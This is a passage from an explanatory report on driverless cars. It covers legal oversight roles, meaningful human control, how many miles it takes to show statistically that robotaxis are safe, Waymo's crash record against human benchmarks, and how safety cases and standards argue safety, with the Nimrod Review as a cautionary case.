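Article 14 does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, which fall mainly under the EU's separate vehicle legislation. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under that legislation, so the article could shape future vehicle rules. A robotaxi company does not have to comply with it today. Where the article does apply directly, the EU has postponed its duties until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

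In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle and authorise manoeuvres. If the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops safely and proposes a way forward, which the supervisor assesses and may approve. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, but must respond to warnings about its condition and contact the passengers if it enters a minimal risk condition. The vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must enter a minimal risk condition if the connection fails.

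A German supervisor's work resembles that of a Waymo agent, but German law makes the supervisor a legal role with defined duties, while Waymo largely defines its agents' role itself. Britain instead places duties on a licensed operator, usually a company. Germany's approach makes it clearer who should have answered a request, but it would not by itself have solved the problem in San Francisco, because a supervisor with a legal duty to respond can still have too many vehicles waiting.

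The first UN rules for automated driving leave this work largely undefined. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group listed remote assistance among the matters the original rules did not address.

### Control without a person at the wheel

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a way to judge such arrangements in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They were writing largely about autonomous weapons and the fear that nobody would truly control or answer for a killing. They argued that a person can control a system without operating it at every moment, provided the system meets two conditions.

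The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. A car must change its behaviour when a pedestrian steps out, in the way those people's reasons require, but it does not need to understand why the pedestrian's life matters. The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person in its design or operation who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

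Tracking can succeed with nobody at the wheel. A driverless taxi brakes for a pedestrian because its designers wanted it to protect people and built it to detect them. Tracking can also fail with a person at the wheel, as it did in Tempe, where Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise argue that meaningful control is hard to achieve in Level 2 cars.

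The power cut shows a different failure of tracking. Stopping at a dark junction was a reasonable way to avoid a collision. But when a stopped car blocks an ambulance, there is a strong reason to move it, and some of the cars did not respond to that reason. Remote staff understood the reason but could not get those cars to move in time.

Tracing is harder to judge. The passenger fails the test because they know little about the software. A remote agent may understand one junction for a few seconds but not the whole system. The three members of Waymo's board are better candidates, since they see the evidence and approve each release. But approving software for a whole fleet is very different from choosing how one car should behave at one junction. If a crash results from a small flaw that twelve teams missed, it may be possible to trace the crash to the board's approval without finding anyone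 who could reasonably have foreseen it.

### Is distant oversight real oversight?

A critic could say that all of this is oversight in name only. The software controls when it contacts a remote agent and whether it uses the agent's help. Remote agents cannot prevent a collision that develops in two seconds. Neither can the executives who approve a release, and they work for the company that profits from it.

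The overseers' inability to stop a collision as it happens matters less than it first appears, because a person in the driving seat often cannot stop it either. Rafaela Vasquez had a steering wheel and a brake pedal and still did not look up in time. People who oversee the whole system have powers that she lacked. They can change how every car behaves at a dark junction, keep the fleet out of heavy snow or suspend the service. If they use these powers well, they can prevent thousands of dangerous situations.

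This reply works only if the overseers notice problems and act on them, and if outsiders can check that they do. Waymo changed its software after the power cut, but six months earlier, in June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers had struggled to get an effective response from Waymo's hotline during an emergency. At a hearing in March 2026, a company representative could not tell city supervisors how many extra staff Waymo had hired for surges, and would not commit to connecting the fire department's "avoid the area" alerts to the cars' software.

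Outsiders also lack the data to judge Waymo's oversight. The company claims that the detailed records of its stops are confidential, so San Francisco cannot see how long each one lasted or whether it was near a fire station. The city has asked California's utilities commission to reject that claim.

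## How safe is safe enough, and how many miles prove it

Outsiders who cannot inspect Waymo's oversight can still count its crashes. They need a threshold to decide whether the count is low enough. They also need to know how far the cars have driven, because a clean record over few miles may only be luck.

### Three thresholds

An automated driving system could count as safe enough if it poses no unreasonable risk, causes less harm than average drivers, or drives at least as well as a competent and careful person. Regulators can combine these standards, and new UN rules require both freedom from unreasonable risk and the level of a competent and careful driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports this for the January 2026 draft, and UN News (2026) reports it for the rules in June.

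"Unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold. The maker lists the ways its system could cause harm, sets a limit for each and presents evidence that the system stays within it. This approach can catch a dangerous behavior, such as passing stopped school buses, in a car with an excellent overall record, but its weakness is that the maker sets many of the limits. Under EU law, makers are also expected to document that their systems are free of unreasonable safety risks.

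The average driver is an easier yardstick, because governments already collect crash reports and estimate how far people drive. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. According to *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of fatal US crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent.

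Suppose average drivers have 100 fatal crashes over some distance, 41 of them involving alcohol, and that sober drivers cover 99 percent of that distance. If sober drivers covered all of it, they would have about 60 fatal crashes. Automated cars that had 80 would be 20 percent safer than average drivers but about a third more dangerous than sober ones. The gap between automated cars and sober drivers is probably smaller than that, since some of the 41 crashes would have happened without the alcohol.

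Britain has chosen the stricter comparison in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which calls for principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. The Law Commissions had earlier consulted on this standard and two others: a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed beyond that.

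Nobody can calculate the crash rate of careful drivers, because no official figures show how many miles they drive. In a consultation that opened in June 2026, the British government therefore proposed to judge vehicles on their behaviour, such as how well they anticipate hazards, obey traffic rules and adapt to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific model, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. UN guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers explain how they apply the concept of a careful driver and treats no single approach as better, so two companies could claim to meet the same threshold after different tests.

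The British government expects that vehicles that drive carefully in tests will make the roads safer. That is plausible, but only crash data can confirm it.

Some respondents wanted a standard above the careful driver. The government replied that nobody had defined a higher standard that could be measured, and that requiring one would delay the safety benefits. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* similarly argues for early release, because the vehicles improve as they gain experience on the road. In RAND's modelling, as Waymo describes it, releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument depends on the early cars being safer than human drivers, and a slight advantage is harder to prove than a large one.

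### How many miles without a death

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without killing anyone. If its true death rate is *r* per mile and deaths occur independently, the probability of such a clean record is e^(−*rn*). A rate is hard to believe if it would have given the fleet less than a 5 percent chance of getting this far without a death. The limit is therefore the rate at which

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

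By the statistical rule of three, 100 million miles with no deaths gives a 95 percent upper bound of 3 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the highest rate consistent with the record at that confidence level, and the true rate may be much lower.

The rule can also be rearranged to give the distance needed to reach a target. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, who made this figure well known, calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release.

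If the fleet has a single death, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the fleet needs about 435 million miles to show that its rate is below the human one. With the stricter threshold of the sober driver in the earlier example, even a fleet with no deaths would need about 460 million miles.

### Proving an improvement

Showing that a fleet is modestly better than human drivers takes far longer. Suppose its true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would kill about 54 people and the fleet about 43. Chance makes a count of 43 vary by about its square root, 6.6, in either direction. For 95 percent confidence, Kalra and Paddock required a gap of 1.645 times this variation, or about 11 deaths, which is the difference between 54 and 43. If *h* is the human rate and *s* is the fleet's rate, the general formula is

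*n* = *s* × (1.645 / (*h* − *s*))².

A fleet that drove this far would still have only an even chance of passing the test, because its count could easily come out above 43. It would need 11 billion miles to raise that chance to 80 percent (80 percent power, in statistical terms), and 215 billion to have the same chance of showing a 5 percent improvement.

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
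|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if it has no such events | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if close to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million |

Injuries need far fewer miles because they are about 70 times as common as deaths.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper published by SAE International, objected that RAND and others had used a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Kalra and Paddock limited this method to cases with more than 30 expected events, and 43 deaths meets that condition. But they also charted much larger improvements, for which the objection is correct. For an 80 percent improvement, their formula gives only 78 million miles, which must be too low because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million.

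An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles. Human drivers would cause an average of 6.3 deaths over that distance, so a fleet with two or fewer could claim a lower death rate than human drivers with 95 percent confidence. A fleet that was truly 80 percent safer would have an 87 percent chance of recording two or fewer deaths.

At its recent pace, Waymo could cover those 580 million miles in about a year and a half. Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, put its total at over 220 million miles to March 2026, and the company had added about 50 million more by the end of June. However, Kalra and Paddock asked whether testing could prove safety before release, and Waymo is accumulating this evidence while already carrying public passengers.

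### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its human benchmark is an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
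| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The counts behind the first row are small. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, a reduction of 94.82 percent. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 expected crashes, so Waymo had about 3, apparently two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

Luck could have kept the number down to three. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives a range for the long-run average. At the upper end is the average *m* that would produce three crashes or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time:

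e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6) = 0.025, so *m* ≈ 8.8.

At the lower end, an average of about 0.6 crashes would produce three or more only 2.5 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or from 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. This is 85 to 99 percent below the human benchmark of 58 crashes, so luck alone is a poor explanation for the difference. The benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the true human figure to fall inside the interval.

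Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and the types of road its cars use, which leaves out freeways. It counts the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but would look twice as bad against a benchmark of one crash per 200 miles.

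The next step adjusts for location. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs. If Waymo does 80 percent of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, its benchmark is 3.4 crashes per million miles, even if most human driving in the county is suburban. The adjustment is reasonable because busy streets produce more crashes. Waymo cannot make the same adjustment for time of day, because its mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

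Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which the US road safety regulator estimates are 32 percent of the total. This raises the human rate for crashes with any injury by almost half. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in these crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so the correction cannot explain the reduction in serious crashes.

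A different gap in the data could make Waymo look safer than it is. The company counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms a serious or fatal injury, and marks the crash as "unknown" if it cannot obtain the report in time. But even with five more serious crashes, eight in all, the reduction would still be at least 73 percent.

### An independent count

Waymo's employees produced these results, using methods the company chose. The company has published those methods in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can check its crashes against the reports that a federal order requires. But critics cited by Quartz want more independent evaluations.

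The best independent check so far is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. Waymo's website quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners", but the study used its own method. The researchers read the description of each reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. This let them compare similar crashes, since a company must report scrapes that most drivers would ignore.

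They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's rate was 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas, with a 95 percent interval from 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The result depends on which crashes the researchers chose to count, and they may have left out some that belonged. Federal data list police involvement for 16 percent of the crashes the researchers classed as too minor to report. If the same share applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, and all those with police involvement should have counted, the count would rise by about 49. Waymo's rate would still be about 44 percent below the human rate. Police may attend a minor scrape because the car has no driver, so this adjustment probably adds too many crashes.

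The study also shows how much the benchmark depends on location. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27. The under-reporting correction accounts for a small part of this difference. Most of it probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area without giving extra weight to the busy districts where Waymo drives.

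A severe test is to compare Waymo's published injury rate for all cities, 0.67, with the human rate of 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues found without correcting for location or under-reporting. Waymo's rate is still 55 percent lower. Waymo therefore has an advantage whichever benchmark is used, though its size depends heavily on the choice.

The check is not fully independent, because Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and only Waymo had published enough for this comparison. The 68 percent reduction and Waymo's own results therefore cannot show whether vehicles from Tesla, Zoox or any other company are safe.

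### Roads, cars and fault

The benchmark excluded freeways, which was fair while Waymo's driverless cars stayed off them, but the comparison doesn't measure how safely the cars drive there. Freeways accounted for 22 percent of the police-reported human crashes in the study by Teoh and colleagues. As Waymo takes passengers onto faster roads, where it has already had problems, it needs a separate comparison for those roads.

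Waymo's cars are also newer than the average human-driven car, and newer cars have better safety equipment. This probably explains a little of the difference, but in a study of insurance claims that Waymo cites, Waymo's cars had far fewer claims than even recent models with human drivers.

A larger problem is that many driverless cars are empty. Of the 64 Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) estimated the effect using the companies' federal reports. Among the more severe crashes, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. When the automated car had a passenger, its figure rose to 44 percent. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human-driven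 cars.

Raising Waymo's overall injury rate in the same proportion would bring it to about 1.04 per million miles, still 72 percent below its benchmark. This correction is rough, since cars with passengers may take different routes, at different times, from empty ones. Crashes that inflate an airbag are a better check, because a Waymo's airbags inflate even if the car is empty, and the reduction in those crashes is 82 percent. Having fewer people in danger also benefits the public, though it is not evidence of better driving.

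Jang compared the mix of crash types between automated cars and human drivers, using a language model to classify the written descriptions. The study did not measure how often automated cars crash, so it needed no mileage figures and could include every company that files reports. Crashes in which one car turned across another's path made up less than half as large a share for automated cars as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller. The finding on turns is less secure, because the federal data offer no direct way to check how well the model recognised them.

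Jang also found that towing can be a misleading sign of a serious crash, because companies tow an automated car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When any tow counts, reversing crashes look about ten times as common among automated cars as among human-driven ones, but this excess disappears when only tows of the other vehicle count.

Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault, which makes its results look worse than if it counted only the crashes its cars caused. Teoh and colleagues thought the Waymo car was the main contributor in only 5 of the 64 crashes, and possibly in 5 more. But a legally blameless car can still be dangerous if it brakes so suddenly that other drivers run into it. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. Either abrupt braking or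 unusually careful driving could produce this pattern. Careful driving fits better with Teoh and colleagues' finding that other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40 percent less often than they did human-driven cars, although the interval for that result just includes no difference.

### What is known about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in the federal crash reports for Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. This is weak evidence of Waymo's safety. In the same areas, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet of average drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles and have a one in three chance of having none.

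The rate of 2.2 is twice the one Kalra and Paddock used because they counted people killed on all American roads, while the 2.2 figure is based on every vehicle in a fatal crash on urban roads, excluding freeways. With 2.2 as the target, a fleet with no fatal crashes would need to drive about 136 million miles to show that it meets the target, instead of 275 million.

Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths for the period to June 2026, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. Its category of serious injury or worse includes fatal crashes, so at most about three of the crashes it counted were fatal, apart from any with missing police reports. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance, if the 2.2 rate still applies. If one or none of Waymo's three was fatal, its fatal crash rate is probably lower than the human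 one, but if two or three were, luck could explain the difference.

Waymo also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. However, reconstructing human crashes cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only software would cause.

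### What a crash rate leaves out

During the San Francisco power cut, a Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The delay did not count towards the company's crash rate, and it would not have counted even if the patient had died as a result.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, the crash does not count. This matches the police data, which leave out human-driven vehicles in the same position. But if Waymo's cars stop in traffic more often than human drivers do, the comparison leaves out more harm involving Waymo's cars than harm involving human-driven ones.

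An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. Waymo reports 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 percent above the human one. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 62 percent below the human rate to almost four times as high as it. Neither source gives a figure for wheelchair users, the group that worried the Law Commissions.

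Crashes per mile also don't account for how many miles are driven. Teoh and colleagues warn that the safety benefit could shrink or reverse if robotaxis add traffic. A complete reversal looks unlikely, because at Waymo's reported injury rate, its cars would have to drive between five and six miles for every human-driven mile they replaced to be in as many injury crashes. But if many of their passengers would otherwise have taken a train or walked, the comparison with human drivers gives the wrong measure of the benefit for those trips.

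### New software without a record

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles includes driving by many versions of its software. Waymo defends pooling them by pointing out that smaller groups of miles would give less certain results, and that researchers have long pooled data in the same way for features such as automatic emergency braking. Recent versions also account for more of the total because the fleet has grown. But passengers ride with the current version, which may have driven very few of those miles.

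Suppose the whole fleet uses a new version for three months and drives 50 million miles without a serious crash. By the rule of three, the version's serious-crash rate is probably below 0.06 per million miles, well under the human benchmark of 0.21. Three months of fleet driving can therefore provide good evidence that a single version causes fewer serious injuries than the average human driver does.

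It is much harder to find out whether the new version is worse than the old one. At its current rate, Waymo would average about 0.6 serious crashes in three months, or about 1.1 if an update doubled the rate. One quarter has too few crashes to tell these rates apart, and Waymo has to decide whether to release the update before the new version has carried any passengers. The company relies on its safety case for that decision, and says the crash record is not meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough.

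## How a safety case argues for what testing cannot show

A safety case is an argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe, based on test results, simulations, design documents and the record of earlier software. The railway, nuclear and defence industries used safety cases long before driverless car developers did. The new UN rules rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

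### The parts of the argument

Suppose a developer claims that its car can stop safely if the main computer fails. The evidence is a set of track tests in which engineers cut power to the main computer and a backup stopped the car. The argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim, for instance that the tests covered every speed at which the car may travel. It depends on the assumption that the two computers will not fail together. Then an engineer notices that both draw power from the same battery. This is a defeater, a reason the argument may fail even though every test result is genuine. The developer has to fit a second battery, show that battery failures are rare enough to accept, or withdraw the claim.

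A safety case applies only to a stated use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) quotes the American standard UL 4600, whose definition of a safety case refers to safety "for a given application in a given environment". For example, a case for taxis in Phoenix does not cover lorries there or taxis in Boston.

Developers use hazard analysis to identify the claims a safety case needs. Engineers list the ways the vehicle could hurt someone and trace each one to its possible causes. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains how Waymo's engineers estimate the probability of each cause and the worst harm it could plausibly do, then reduce any risk that exceeds a target. The remedy becomes a requirement, such as a time limit for the backup computer to take over. In the safety case, the developers then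 claim that the car meets the requirement and cite the test results as evidence.

Hazard analysis covers only hazards that someone has thought of, so Waymo also considers how often it discovers new kinds of situation that could cause serious injury. A falling rate suggests that few remain undiscovered, but the rate would also fall if the test cars kept driving the same streets.

### What the standards add

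ISO 26262 covers harm from faults in a vehicle's electronics, such as a short circuit or a software bug that disables the brakes. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver or someone else could prevent it. Hazards that are serious enough get a rating from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous engineering. A potentially fatal hazard in an everyday driving situation gets a B if almost any driver could control it and a D if many could not. Removing the driver therefore raises some hazards to D, and the hardware and software must meet the stricter standard.

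ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. Uber's software in Tempe made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, a weakness that a search for broken parts could have missed. The standard requires developers to look for gaps in the specification, performance limits and foreseeable misuse, as well as the conditions that expose these weaknesses, such as low sun behind a traffic light.

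UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must address but lets the developer decide how to structure it. It also provides for safety performance indicators, measurements of whether a claim in the case still holds once the vehicle is in service.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including machine learning. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes it as guidance for building a structured argument about an AI system throughout the vehicle's life. It includes a warning that some operating conditions might make the argument invalid.

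### Why learned components are hard to argue about

An engineer checking conventional brake software can read a requirement, find the code that implements it and test that code at its limits. This does not work for a neural network that finds traffic cones in camera images, because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels are cones. Developers instead give the network many labelled examples, which partly replace the specification, so a kind of cone missing from the examples is missing from the specification too. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), a safety case under ISO 26262 argues that the safety requirements are complete and that the evidence satisfies them. For a learned component, the developer cannot show that the requirements are complete.

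The inputs are also open-ended. Loba and colleagues call the road an open context, an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time. A brake controller receives pressures within a known range, but a camera may capture a cone lying on its side, or a lorry carrying fifty cones to a building site. The network can also give different answers for two images that look alike to a person, so a correct answer on one does not guarantee a correct answer on the other.

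Retraining weakens the developer's existing evidence. Suppose the old network misses 20 of 10,000 recorded lane closures and the retrained network misses 15, including 10 that the old network handled correctly. Retraining has fixed 15 failures and introduced 10 new ones. The developer has to investigate the new failures, and can reuse old evidence only where it can show that the relevant behaviour has not changed.

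Developers can get around these problems by depending less on the learned component. A separate system can brake for any solid object in the car's path, whether or not the network has identified it. This makes it easier to argue that the car will not hit a wall. It helps much less with a closed lane, because the lane may be empty for hundreds of metres before the first worker.

### A worked argument about closed lanes

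In an invented example, a developer claims that its driverless taxi recognises and avoids closed lanes. The hazard is that the taxi enters a work zone and hits someone. The taxi drives at up to 65 mph on city streets and freeways, by day and night, but not in heavy snow. The developer requires it to enter fewer than one in 10,000 of the closed lanes it meets. The claim needs four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
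|---|---|---|
| The car detects the signs, cones or barriers in time | Detection distances on track and road | Dirt or low sun shortens the range |
| It works out which lane is closed, and from where | Recorded and simulated closures | Crews use a layout that is missing from the data |
| It leaves the lane or stops before the closure | Track runs, and simulation in heavy traffic | Traffic leaves no gap, and the car stops where others may hit it |
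| If unsure, it does not enter | Ambiguous layouts and deliberately wrong remote advice | The software is wrong but confident |

"In time" needs a number. At 65 mph the car covers 29 metres a second. If it takes one second to react and then slows at 3 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is

29 + 29² / (2 × 3) ≈ 170 metres.

At 30 mph the distance is only about 43 metres, so detection that is good enough for city streets may be inadequate for freeways.

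A safety case must also argue that the car acts on what it detects, which is easy to overlook. In an example by Loba and colleagues, a general template for vehicles leaving their operational design domain has claims about detecting the exit but none that the vehicle then carries out its safe stop. The engineers have to add that claim, and the omission suggests that the template itself needs correcting.

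The developer tests the software on public roads with safety drivers aboard. The cars encounter 3,000 closures and enter none. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, but the criterion is one in 10,000. On a test track, the developer stages 200 closures with fallen cones, glare and missing signs, and the car avoids them all. The track tests cover conditions too dangerous or too rare to wait for on the road, but 200 runs are too few to establish a low failure rate.

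In simulation, the software meets 100,000 closures and enters four. The 95 percent upper bound for a count of four is about 9.2, or 0.92 per 10,000 closures, which just meets the criterion. The claim therefore depends on the simulation, so the developer must also argue that the simulation is credible.

Engineers can start by rebuilding the 3,200 real closures in the simulator and comparing the results. If the simulated car detects cones at 190 metres and the real one at 160, the simulator overstates the car's detection range. That error matters because the car needs 170 metres to stop. They can also stage the four simulated failures on the track. If the real car fails in the same way, the simulator has predicted failures that the road tests did not reveal. The mix of simulated closures also has to resemble the real mix. The engineers can check this against records from a city whose data they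 did not use to build the simulator.

They must also check what the simulator feeds to the software. Some simulators skip the cameras and supply a ready-made list of objects, including cones. Those runs can support a claim that the software steers around a closure, but not that it detects one.

Now suppose that one road closure in 2,000 consists only of a sign beside a freeway ramp, with nothing across the road, and that the car never recognises these signs and the simulator contains none. The car's true failure rate is then at least 5 in 10,000, five times the permitted maximum. In 3,000 road closures the car would meet 1.5 of this kind on average, but the chance of meeting none is e^(−1.5), or 22 percent. So the claim could be false even if all the test results were genuine. Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones in April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573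 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

More runs of the same simulations would not remove this defeater. The developer could add ramp signs to the training data and the simulator and then test again. It could also get closure schedules from the road authority, or limit the claim to city streets and keep the taxis off freeways.

### Waymo's method

Waymo organises its safety case around the methods it uses to evaluate each release. For each method, it sets a criterion and argues two sub-claims, that the criterion is reasonable and that the method provides credible evidence that the software meets it. In the closed-lane example, someone would have to defend both the figure of one in 10,000 and the evidence that the car achieves it.

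One of Waymo's methods tests how the software responds when another road user creates a dangerous situation. The software must perform at least as well as a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that this method does not cover dangers the Waymo car creates and that its results are less certain for the most severe crashes, so other methods have to fill those gaps.

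Waymo checks the whole argument with a Case Credibility Assessment. Working from the top down, assessors consider whether each criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together would establish that the service poses no unreasonable risk. Working from the bottom up, they examine how rigorously each method produced its evidence and whether it covered enough situations. Audits and experience on the road help the company check that its staff follow the methods.

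The case is written as tables in ordinary language. Besides the context, argument and evidence, each table has a column for limitations and another for counter-arguments, which records alternative approaches and why the writers rejected them. Waymo added these two columns to combat confirmation bias. The missing ramp signs would have gone under limitations if somebody had noticed them. The writers work independently of the people who run the methods, but those people then check the text for accuracy, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

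Waymo has published this approach but not the safety case itself. In 2025, Favarò and colleagues also left out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. They think the risks cannot yet all be combined into a single figure, so Waymo's leaders must use judgement to weigh the results. Outsiders can assess whether the approach is sensible but cannot tell how close a particular release came to failing.

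Waymo's case is largely an argument that if the company properly applies the methods in its release process, every version of the software it approves will be acceptably safe. This suits software that changes often, because Waymo does not have to write an entirely new case for each update. But a weakness in the process, such as a type of road closure that no method covers, could affect every release.

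### Building the argument during design

Developers have traditionally written the safety case last, from whatever documents the project has produced. Loba and colleagues report that this practice is still widespread in the car industry. If the argument turns out to need evidence that nobody collected, the developer may have to redesign the vehicle, so it will be tempted to build the argument around the evidence it already has.

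They propose developing the vehicle and the argument together. Engineers begin with a general template, fill in the details as they make design decisions, remove claims that do not apply and add any that are missing. After release, they use measurements from the road to check the claims and revise the argument where necessary.

Their example is an automated truck that is not designed for heavy snow. The early argument includes a claim that the truck will detect such snow, so the engineers know from the start that they need sensors for this. They also choose an indicator, the proportion of heavy snowfall that the truck misses. If the figure is too high in service, they may find that they set the threshold badly. They may also have to change the sensors or restrict where the truck can drive.

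This is a sensible way to find missing evidence while there is still time to collect it. But Loba and colleagues have not shown that it produces safer vehicles, since they based the process on published work and expert judgement and illustrated it with one small example. They also say a convincing argument can protect companies and managers from liability after a crash. Someone writing a safety case with a future court case in mind has a reason to play down doubts.

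### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case had missed this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published his findings in 2009. He later discussed them as a judge in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

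The aircraft's manufacturers had taken four years to write the case. No engineers or other personnel at the Nimrod's home base took part, and few knew the case existed. Fuel lay close to 400-degree pipes in a compartment without a fire suppression system, and the case did not address this. It left 40 percent of the risks unresolved or without proper remedies, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

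The Review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this, although age and heavier use were making the aircraft more dangerous.

Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. They were long and obscure, and trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. They were also written to show that equipment was safe rather than to find reasons why it might not be. He warned that the branching diagrams engineers use to lay out claims, some of them yards long, can give false comfort. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard many of the same complaints.

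The Nimrod safety case was an extreme failure, and it covered an aircraft designed decades earlier. It does not show how often safety cases go wrong. But the developer of a driverless car has at least as strong an incentive to conclude that its product is safe, and the car's software changes much more often than an aircraft does.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", shortening them and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role in writing them. In December 2009 the Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to the statement *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

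### Making a safety case easier to refute

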